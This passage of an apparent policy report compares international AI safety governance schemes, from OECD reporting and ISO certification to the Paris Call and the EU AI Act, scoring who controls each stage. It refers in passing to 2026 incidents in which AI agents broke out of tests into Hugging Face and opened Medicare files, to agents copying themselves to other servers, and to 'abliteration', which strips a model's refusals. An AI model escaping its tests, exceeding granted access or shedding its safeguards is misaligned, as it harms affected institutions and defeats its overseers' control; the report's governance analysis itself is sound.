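Most questions are open-ended, so a company can answer in its own words and leave out whatever it considers confidential. The OECD's staff check that the submission is complete, but they do not visit the company or audit its answers. The OECD then publishes the report under the company's name and expects an update every year, though a company that never reports, or stops reporting, faces no penalty. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

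Publishing these reports still has some value, because a false statement in a signed report can embarrass a company later, and rivals and journalists can compare companies' answers to the same question. How informative the answers are depends on how companies comply.

When the reporting framework is scored on the five stages of control, the OECD has a smaller share than either industry or the states, even though the framework carries its name. The G7 governments set the agenda, so the states get the full point for that stage. For writing the rules, the states might get 0.6, the OECD 0.2 because its staff drafted the questions, and industry 0.2 because companies tested them. Industry gets the full point for carrying out the rules and 0.8 for monitoring, since the companies report on themselves. The OECD gets the other 0.2 for its completeness check. Nobody controls enforcement. With equal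 weights, industry scores 0.40, the states 0.32 and the OECD 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 assigned to nobody.

### Standards that companies can be audited against

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards for products ranging from screws to software. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, but experts who work for companies do much of the drafting. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Members can therefore be outvoted, which is a form of pooling, although the result does not bind them.

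The main AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. To meet it, a company decides which of its activities the standard will cover, writes an AI policy, assesses risks, chooses controls and audits itself. It can then hire an outside certification body to check all this. A certificate lasts three years, with a check each year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

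Unlike the Hiroshima code, this voluntary standard has an outside check and a consequence for failing it. Its weakness is that auditors examine whether the company has a sound process for managing risk, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A developer could release a model that helps people make a bioweapon and keep its certificate, provided it had assessed the risk, recorded its reasons and followed its own procedure. The company also pays its certifier, as under the White House Accord.

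International standards can acquire legal force indirectly. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a country's testing rules for AI products differed greatly from an ISO/IEC standard, a trading partner could use the standard to challenge them. This gives standards committees influence over national regulation, and gives companies a good reason to send experts to them.

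### A binding treaty that was not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls it the first binding international treaty on AI. States that join must make sure the design, use and retirement of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

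The treaty's main subject is broader than safety, though its rules on risk assessment and reliability could apply to a dangerous model. States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

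The research exception matters most for loss of control, because the incidents of 2026 happened during tests. An agent that escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers would clearly interfere with people's rights, so the treaty could apply. But somebody has to ask before a test starts whether it "could" interfere with people's rights, and the developer may be the only one who knows about the test.

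States also have a good deal of freedom in how they deal with companies under the treaty. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* explains that a party may either apply the treaty's provisions to private actors directly or take other measures to achieve its aims. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that the EU filed a declaration on this point when it ratified. The EU already regulates many companies through the AI Act. A country without such a law could choose "other measures" and interpret that phrase loosely.

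A Conference of the Parties would read states' reports and discuss how to interpret the treaty, while each state would need a domestic oversight body. The Conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions, so a state that broke its promises would face little at the international level beyond criticism from other members.

None of these mechanisms had started operating by September 2026 because the treaty was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and only the EU had ratified, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but it does not count towards the three because it is not a member state of the Council. The Council of Europe put the number of signatories at 21, including every G7 member. The treaty enters into force at least three months after the fifth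 ratification, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

Portfolio's article draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Governments can take credit for supporting a binding treaty before it imposes many obligations on them. Under the law of treaties, a signatory must still avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but that duty would rarely require a government to inspect a developer.

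### China's proposed organisation

China wants a new body with a wider membership. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the Chinese government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. President Xi repeated the proposal at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that November. The organization was still only a proposal then, and the government had not said publicly who would vote, what members would have to do or whether anyone would check that they did it.

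The proposal emphasised sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries and coordinating rules and standards, which appeals to governments outside both the G7 and the OECD. A headquarters in Shanghai would give China influence over the staff and the agenda, much as choosing the chair and providing the secretariat gave the British government influence over the International AI Safety Report. The organisation would count as a safety initiative only if its charter placed some duty on developers or governments concerning misuse or loss of control.

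### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the day the UN Panel released its brief, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for stronger international oversight. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
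- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described this as a demand for binding safety measures, which overstates the text. The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, and the signatories do not say who would make the tests compulsory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* was more careful, noting that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

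The official page lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They are the Commission's president and the leaders or foreign ministers of Norway, Finland (president and prime minister), Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* got the total right but called Singapore the only Asian country involved, overlooking Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the Emirates. According to Gill, the number had risen to 32 states and the Commission by November.

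The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the September list of signatories. According to the UN Panel's figures, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States and China together therefore produced about 88 per cent of the total, and the signatories at most 12 per cent. The signatories have more influence than their share of models because they can set conditions for those that American and Chinese companies sell in their markets, although they cannot send inspectors to a laboratory in California.

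### What the institution would do

The Call's signatories want the institution to be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Setting standards would be the easiest of these jobs, since ISO, the OECD and the network of safety institutes have already produced material to build on.

To see how the other two might work, suppose the threshold were a model's ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. A developer finds in its own tests that a new model can do this. The developer tells its government, which tells the institution. The institution's experts repeat some of the tests, and then the member states meet. Each step depends on the one before it, and the developer controls the first. The Call also does not specify what the states would do after meeting. They might agree on common safeguards, ask the developer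 to wait, or simply express concern.

According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare what they have, inspectors count and measure it, and the agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

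The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to explain verification, but a model's weights are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone who has a copy can make another in minutes. The chips that train large models are physical and easier to track, so an AI inspectorate might count them and check how companies use them, though counting alone would not show what a finished model can do. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty required most states to accept its full inspections. If an AI body had to wait as long for similar powers, the models it was meant to check would be well out of date.

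AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, also based its objection on timing. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He said that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing the AI Act and the laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The Framework Convention's two-year wait supports his point about speed. But his alternative assumes that the governments with power over the developers want to use it, and no signatory of the Call can make the US government prosecute an American company. Governments can also explore a new institution while enforcing their own laws.

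### The American rejection of global control

The US government opposes such an institution in principle. In September 2025 Trump's adviser Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although its role is only advisory. Two days before Norway and Finland published the Call, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, The Jakarta Post reported.

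American officials have reasons to oppose international oversight besides protecting the industry's profits. In a UN body, governments that censor their own citizens' use of AI would get a vote on rules for American companies. Inspectors from many countries might also learn secrets about the models that could help a rival build its own. And since most of the leading developers are American, the burden of any limit would fall mostly on the United States.

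Countries that had no vote on how OpenAI tests its agents have already had to deal with them, as Australia did when one opened files on its Medicare portal. Under the American position, their only remedy is what Washington or the company offers. The US government does not boycott everything, though. It sent a diplomat to Bridgetown and agreed with China on an incident channel. It seems willing to talk and to make deals it can leave, as long as no international body can make decisions for it.

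### One central institution or a network of bodies

Researchers were debating a central institution well before the Call. Those who want one usually start from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, although it describes four possible bodies with separate jobs. The first would build scientific consensus, the second would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, the third would spread access to the technology, and the fourth would run joint safety research. The UN Panel resembles the first, and the institution in the Call resembles the second.

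The case for putting standards and monitoring in one place is that separate bodies leave gaps and let participants choose among them. A developer that dislikes the OECD's questions can point to its ISO certificate instead, and a government can attend whichever summit requires the least commitment. Poor countries also cannot send experts to every meeting. The UN Panel's preliminary report supports part of this case. It describes dozens of governance instruments that are fragmented across jurisdictions and rarely tested for their real effect, and says the institutions for independent risk assessment "remain embryonic".

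Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined the history of other international regimes in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a central body could have more political weight and make participation easier. But they also found that such bodies are slow to create and change, and that founders may have to weaken the rules until they require very little in order to attract every important state. They concluded that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

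A defender of centralisation can answer that fragmented arrangements also become hard to change, because each year that governments rely on voluntary summits, more officials and companies have an interest in keeping them. The defender can add that a central body can start with a narrow task, such as confirming reports of serious incidents, and take on others when members trust it.

In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argue that states compete too fiercely over AI to hand real power to a new international body, and that existing international institutions are already struggling to function. They would rather strengthen and connect the existing bodies. Kerry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution similarly favour a network in which summits, standards bodies and safety institutes each do part of the work. One advantage of a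 network is that it can keep operating when a member rejects an agreement. When the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, the safety institutes could still test models together.

A network has trouble with verification because its members all rely on voluntary access and none can insist on it. If a developer hid a dangerous result, the OECD would publish the developer's incomplete answers, the ISO auditor would find its procedures in order, and the safety institutes would test only the version they received. Supporters of a network can fairly reply that a central body without the United States and China would not find the hidden result either. On present evidence that reply is convincing, so for the next few years the network is the only realistic choice for most purposes. The reply is weaker as an argument about what governments should work towards, because the two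 states could reverse their refusal to join, perhaps after a serious accident.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager and other researchers, proposes a way to build a central body before every country agrees to join. The proposal is modeled on civil aviation. The UN's aviation agency audits whether each country supervises its airlines properly, but leaves regulating the airlines to national regulators. Other countries can restrict flights from states with poor supervision. An AI body could likewise certify countries, and its members could refuse to import AI products from countries that fail or refuse to sell them chip-making equipment.

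If the European Union, Canada, Australia and the other signatories of the Call did this together, American developers would have a commercial reason to want their government certified. But the US government might respond with tariffs, and some signatories would probably give in. An import ban would also have less effect on a model that its developer uses only in-house, and it would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in.

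## Initiatives in which governments and companies share control

Many initiatives try to combine governments' authority over developers with developers' knowledge of their own models. Governments may know little about those models, and a developer cannot bind its rivals. Control is shared when governments or international bodies and companies each hold real power over at least one of the five stages. This definition is broad enough to include California's SB 53 and arguably even the White House Accord, so an analyst also has to find out which stages governments or international bodies control.

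In Seoul in 2024, governments obtained a promise from companies and let them fill in the details. In Paris in 2026, both governments and companies made promises. In the European Union, companies help work out the details of a law, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them for breaking it.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Another four (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later. Three of the twenty are Chinese, so the pledge includes developers whose own government did not sign the statement that other governments agreed at the same summit.

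Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to explain:

- how it assesses a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training
- the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- how it will keep risks below those thresholds
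- what it will do if a model reaches them

The companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This commitment is as strict as anything in the laws of California or New York, but each company sets its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate".

One developer might decide that a model is intolerable if it gives a biology student useful help with a dangerous virus, while another might decide that a model is intolerable only if it can guide a complete beginner through the whole process. The first company might have to abandon a model that the second could sell, and both would have kept their promise.

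The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good, but they should share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. The commitments gave governments no right of inspection, and the only penalty for missing the deadline was bad publicity.

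Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before the summit. The governments gave the practice a common outline and a deadline, and got other developers to promise the same. This was a useful contribution, but it left industry with most of the control.

### Who signed the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security cites the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. The main difference is that governments also signed the Call and took on duties themselves.

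Official sources differ on which governments signed on the first day, 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc names the same six, as does Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Government.nl adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and Global News also counted Japan among the first supporters.

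All three governments whose signatures are disputed took part in the meeting, so Dutch officials may have listed participants as signatories. Libnanews offers a little evidence for this. It reported that Finland's president confirmed his country's support for the declaration, but it described the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as offering the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, as stressing that states could monitor models in different ways. These descriptions don't establish whether Britain or Japan signed.

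The Canadian list has ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI. Four civil society and research groups also signed, including LawZero, the safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded.

The Call stayed open to new signatories. Macron later counted 18 heads of state or government, so between nine and twelve joined after the first day, depending on which list is right. He also counted 11 AI leaders, which suggests that only one more company joined. Governments seem to have been much easier to recruit, perhaps because the text requires less of them.

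The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, even though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Of the six companies on the Frontier Model Forum's mid-2025 list, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. BetaKit questioned how effective the commitments could be without wider support, especially from the two countries that lead in AI.

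### What each side promised in Paris

Signatories "commit" to some things in the official text and only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others, so they break a promise only if they fail to do what they committed to.

| Who | Firm commitments | Weaker statements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Disclose models' capabilities, limits and known risks; support independent evaluation where appropriate; build ways to shut models down; work on a clear governance structure | Removing a model's safeguards is a risk; real-time monitoring and internal attempts to break a model's defences are important |
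| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Both | Create a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format; comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; share information and early warnings | Common categories for incidents would be valuable; a new mechanism for cooperation may be worth exploring |

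Press summaries can blur this difference. ABC Color reported that policymakers had committed to clarifying liability and planned to create channels for whistleblowers. In the English text, governments commit to the channels but only recognize the need for clearer liability, so a government could leave its liability law unchanged without breaking a commitment.

The companies firmly promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A developer that already gives a safety institute a few days with each model could continue as before. BetaKit's description, that the firms will permit "some independent testing", seems about right.

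The promise on shutdown mechanisms is stronger. It covers training and internal use, so it applies at the stage when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But it covers only operations the developer controls, so it does not apply to an agent that has copied itself to someone else's server.

Open models raise a similar problem. The developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that finds the internal signal behind a model's refusals and removes it, but they promise nothing specific about it. This may be partly because abliteration is hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights, and several signatories publish open models.

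The joint promise to comply with national safety standards has the most legalistic wording in the text, but what it requires depends on where a company operates. In France or the Netherlands, the standards come largely from EU law, which companies must already follow. In a country with no such standards, the promise requires nothing until the government sets or recognises some.

No one is responsible for checking whether signatories keep these promises, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Stanciuc also noted that the signatories did not agree on any shared limits for risk, so on this point Paris went no further than Seoul. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the statement's content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

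The planned public repository is the best answer to this criticism. If developers published test results in the same format, outsiders could compare models without relying on each company's own warnings. They could also see which signatories had published nothing. However, signatories could still decline to contribute or withhold findings they consider too sensitive.

The official versions differ slightly. The Élysée and Dutch texts list "verification" among the areas where signatories want immediate results. The Canadian page omits it, possibly because it is an earlier version. No specific promise depends on the word, but anyone arguing that the signatories accepted outside verification should say which text they are using.

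### Macron's condition for market access

Macron's proposal to make the Call's principles a condition of market access would give the Call the penalty it lacks. If access required only a signature, Google could sign without changing how it tests its models. If companies had to follow the principles, officials would have to decide when an independent evaluation is "appropriate" and replace the Call's flexible wording with rules that a court could apply.

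France probably could not impose the condition alone. EU law sets the rules for selling AI models across the single market, so a French ban on a model that met those rules could be challenged. Macron would therefore need the help of the EU's institutions, but Al Bayan noted that the list of participants in the Paris meeting included no official EU representatives.

### From a legal duty to a fine in the EU

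Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for other products. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* groups these duties under transparency, documentation and risk management. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model.

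The Act has stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model below that line if it is capable enough, so a developer does not automatically escape by training more efficiently. The provider of such a model must:

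1. evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave
2. assess and reduce systemic risks
3. report serious incidents
4. protect the model against theft and attack

The Act describes these duties in only a few lines, which leaves developers to guess how much testing is enough. The law therefore provides for a code of practice. The AI Office, part of the Commission, chose independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

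The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. As in Seoul, each company writes a safety framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model, unless the company can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or cannot find a qualified evaluator.

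The AI Office receives a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith. A company has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

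Companies can choose whether to sign the code. A signatory can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties. A company that does not sign has to show this in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for breaking the code alone. A signatory that leaves the code is still bound by the Act, so it gains far less than it would by leaving a purely voluntary scheme.

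By August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed all three chapters of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

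Google signed this code but was not among the first signatories of the Paris Call, which had no penalties. This is consistent with the idea that developers are more willing to sign a document that helps them meet an existing duty, though one company's choices are weak evidence.

The AI Office said that for the first year it would presume good faith from signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code, and would help them comply rather than treat them as having broken their commitments. This gave companies a reason to sign early, but it also meant that the Act's duties applied for a year before anyone could punish a breach.

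That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. It can now:

- demand documents and information from a provider
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code
- require a provider to reduce a risk
- restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

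A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must first let the company respond to its findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act has a gap for models used inside companies, where the incidents of 2026 happened. A provider must deal with risks that arise while it develops a model it sells in Europe. But according to a recital of the Act, a model that a company uses only for internal work may fall outside the rules if that work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights in the EU. An escaped agent could affect those rights, but someone would have to foresee the danger before the escape, as under the Council of Europe's treaty.

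### Neither a state nor an ordinary international body

The EU resembles a state in its dealings with AI companies. Its regulations apply in all 27 member countries without national parliaments having to pass them. The Commission, rather than national authorities, enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

The EU has only the powers that its members have given it by treaty, and a member can leave, as Britain did. The EU has no army or police force of its own to send to a developer's offices. The AI Act also leaves national security to the member states, so it does not cover models that a country uses only for defence.

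Calling the EU an international body would also be misleading. In Hooghe and Marks's terms, it combines extensive pooling with extensive delegation. Governments can adopt a law like the AI Act, together with the elected European Parliament, if 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population agree. The law also binds the governments that were outvoted. Commission officials can then fine a company without a vote by member states. The UN and the OECD have nothing comparable for AI.

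An analyst could reasonably put the EU in its own category. Counting the AI Act as a state initiative makes state-led initiatives look better at working across borders than they usually are, while counting it as an international-body initiative hides how little power most of these bodies have. If a comparison allows only these two categories, the analyst should calculate the results both ways.

Here we treat governments and the EU together as public authorities and estimate their share of control over each stage. The rest belongs to companies, independent experts or nobody. As before, these estimates are judgements.

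| Stage | Seoul commitments | Paris Call | AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Writing the rules | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Carrying them out | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Monitoring | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Enforcing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Public share, equal weights** | **0.20** | **0.34** | **0.66** |

The Paris Call gets 0.2 for carrying out the rules because governments have to set up the whistleblower channels. The AI Act also gets 0.2 because the law and the code specify some of the methods, such as the use of outside evaluators. Its monitoring score is no higher than 0.5 because the Commission usually depends on the company's own reports, although it can inspect a model.

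Enforcement accounts for 0.20 of the 0.32 difference in score between the Paris Call and the AI Act. If governments made the Call's principles an enforceable legal condition of market access, the Call's score would rise from 0.34 to 0.54 with no other changes.

### Do companies soften the rules they help to write?

Supporters of shared control say it combines companies' expertise with the state's legal authority. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI described a simpler division of labour. "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules," he said, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. In practice the two roles overlap, because officials need the companies' knowledge to decide which tests to require.

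The EU's code draws on this expertise and goes further than either the Act or the companies' own policies would have alone. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks, and the code explains how, using frameworks that companies had already tried. The code also adds commitments that companies had not generally made, such as sending a regulator a report on every model and reporting the worst incidents within two days.

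Critics reply that a company invited to explain the rules will also try to weaken them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model providers had better access to the drafting than others. Providers attended special workshops with the experts in charge, while civil society groups had fewer chances to make their case.

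Some changes between the drafts support the critics. The first draft named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process the month that draft came out because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information. The final version no longer names automated AI research as a systemic risk, but companies still have to consider it as a capability that could lead to one.

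The timing of reports also drew criticism. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, objected that the AI Office would get important information only once a model was on the market. By then, a dangerous model could have thousands of users, although the Office can order its withdrawal.

It is not clear from these changes alone that company lobbying caused them. The experts also had to stay within the Act, which defines systemic risk in terms of the most advanced models' capabilities, and many discriminatory systems are not advanced. Governments applied pressure too. The American mission to the EU objected to the code in April 2025, which might help explain later changes but not those in the March draft. A better test of lobbying's influence would compare each company's comments with the changes that followed.

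The softening was also uneven. Loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons stayed on the list of named risks in every version, and the requirement for outside evaluation stayed, with exceptions. The final code restored part of what the third draft had removed by requiring companies to look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. Someone concerned mainly with discrimination could reasonably feel that the companies won. Protections against misuse and loss of control were weakened less, although the removal of automated AI research from the list looks worse now that developers increasingly use their own models for it.

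Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence that companies did not get their way, since a company can complain about rules it has already managed to weaken. The Commission's legal position is a better reply to the critics. If the experts had produced an inadequate code, or none by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself. The companies therefore could not block the rules by refusing to cooperate, and they had to persuade people who had another option.

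In Seoul, by contrast, Britain and South Korea had no law ready to use if companies rejected the commitments, so they had to accept thresholds that each company wrote for itself. Companies that help to write rules will probably soften them somewhat in either case, but less so when officials can legally proceed without them. Officials also need enough expertise to recognise a bad draft, so the AI Office has to compete with developers for staff.

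## Comparing scope, bindingness and membership side by side

A government can control every stage of an initiative that covers few developers or requires little of them, so a control score needs other measures alongside it. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compared AI rules in the EU, the United States, Britain and China and found that earlier studies rarely applied consistent criteria. One of its five criteria is whether rules effectively address harm, which nobody can learn from a legal text. Bindingness, scope, coverage, speed and legitimacy are easier to compare, because an analyst can judge them mostly from an initiative's wording, dates and list of members.

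### Bindingness

An initiative is binding to the extent that it creates legal duties that are clear and that somebody other than the participants can apply. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, divide this quality into three dimensions and give a scale for each:

- **Obligation** is whether a rule legally binds those who accept it. The scale has six steps, from a text that explicitly denies any intention to be bound up to an unconditional legal duty. Escape clauses and appeals to "endeavour" come in between.
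- **Precision** is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires. At the bottom of its five steps, nobody can determine whether a participant has complied. At the top, only narrow questions of interpretation remain.
- **Delegation** is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules. One scale runs from political bargaining up to courts, and another from a forum for negotiations up to binding regulations with central enforcement.

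How binding an agreement is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives to outsiders can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, for example, is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone outside the governments that signed it.

Here is one initiative of each kind, with the steps reduced to low, medium and high:

| Initiative | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
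|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum sharing agreement (industry) | Low | Low | Low |
| California's SB 53 (state) | High | Medium | High |
| Council of Europe convention (international body) | Medium | Low | Low |
| EU AI Act with its code (shared) | High | Medium | High |

SB 53 gets only a medium score for precision because its reporting deadlines are exact but each developer writes its own safety limits. The convention loses points for obligation because states can choose "other measures" for private companies and leave out national security. That score applies only once the convention is in force, because it has no parties to bind until then.

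The AI Act states its main duties in a few lines, but the Commission and the EU's courts could work out what those duties require in particular cases. American courts have done this with the general words of the Sherman Act for more than a century. Abbott and colleagues use that act as their example of imprecise rules with strong delegation, which they regard as nearly equal to the hardest law. The convention's rules are also imprecise, but it has no court to develop them, so each government can mostly interpret its own duties.

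Governments can strengthen a weak treaty by adding a protocol. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague, and two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed rules. The Council of Europe's members could likewise add a protocol on frontier models once their convention is in force.

A more binding commitment is not necessarily a stricter one. Abbott and colleagues warn that a declaration without legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty. In Seoul, companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 is more binding but requires less, because it sets no such limit of its own. A precise rule can also be easy to meet. If drivers normally go at 50 miles per hour, a sign that tells them to drive slowly may slow them down more than a limit of 55. Likewise, a 15-day deadline for reporting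 incidents changes nothing for a developer that already reports within a week.

The voluntary EU code is harder to classify. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation goes too far, since Meta refused and kept its access to the market. But companies are under more pressure to sign the code than an ordinary pledge, because refusing means giving up smaller fines. The table accounts for this by scoring the code together with the Act.

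### Scope

An initiative's scope is the range of risks, stages and actors that its duties cover. The stage matters because a rule about release cannot stop an agent from escaping during training. In the table below, "yes" means a specific duty or promise, "part" means general or conditional wording, and "no" means nothing relevant.

| Initiative | Misuse | Loss of control | Training | Internal use | Before release | After release | Who has the duty |
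|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Developers |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers |
| China's 2023 measures | Part | No | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Developers |
| Council of Europe convention | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | States |
| Seoul commitments | Part | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Developers |
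| Paris Call | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Both |
| AI Act and code | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Developers |

Seoul is rated "part" for both risks because the companies decide which severe risks their frameworks address. The Paris Call covers training and internal use best because it includes a promise to build shutdown mechanisms for both. All three laws impose firm duties before and after release, but only SB 53 imposes one for internal use. Lawmakers find it easier to regulate a product on sale than work inside a laboratory, and most of their legal powers were designed for products.

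A duty on states takes longer to affect developers. Under the convention, a government has to pass or adapt a law before any developer needs to change what it does, and two governments may write very different laws. But a state can create a liability rule or a regulator, which no developer can do.

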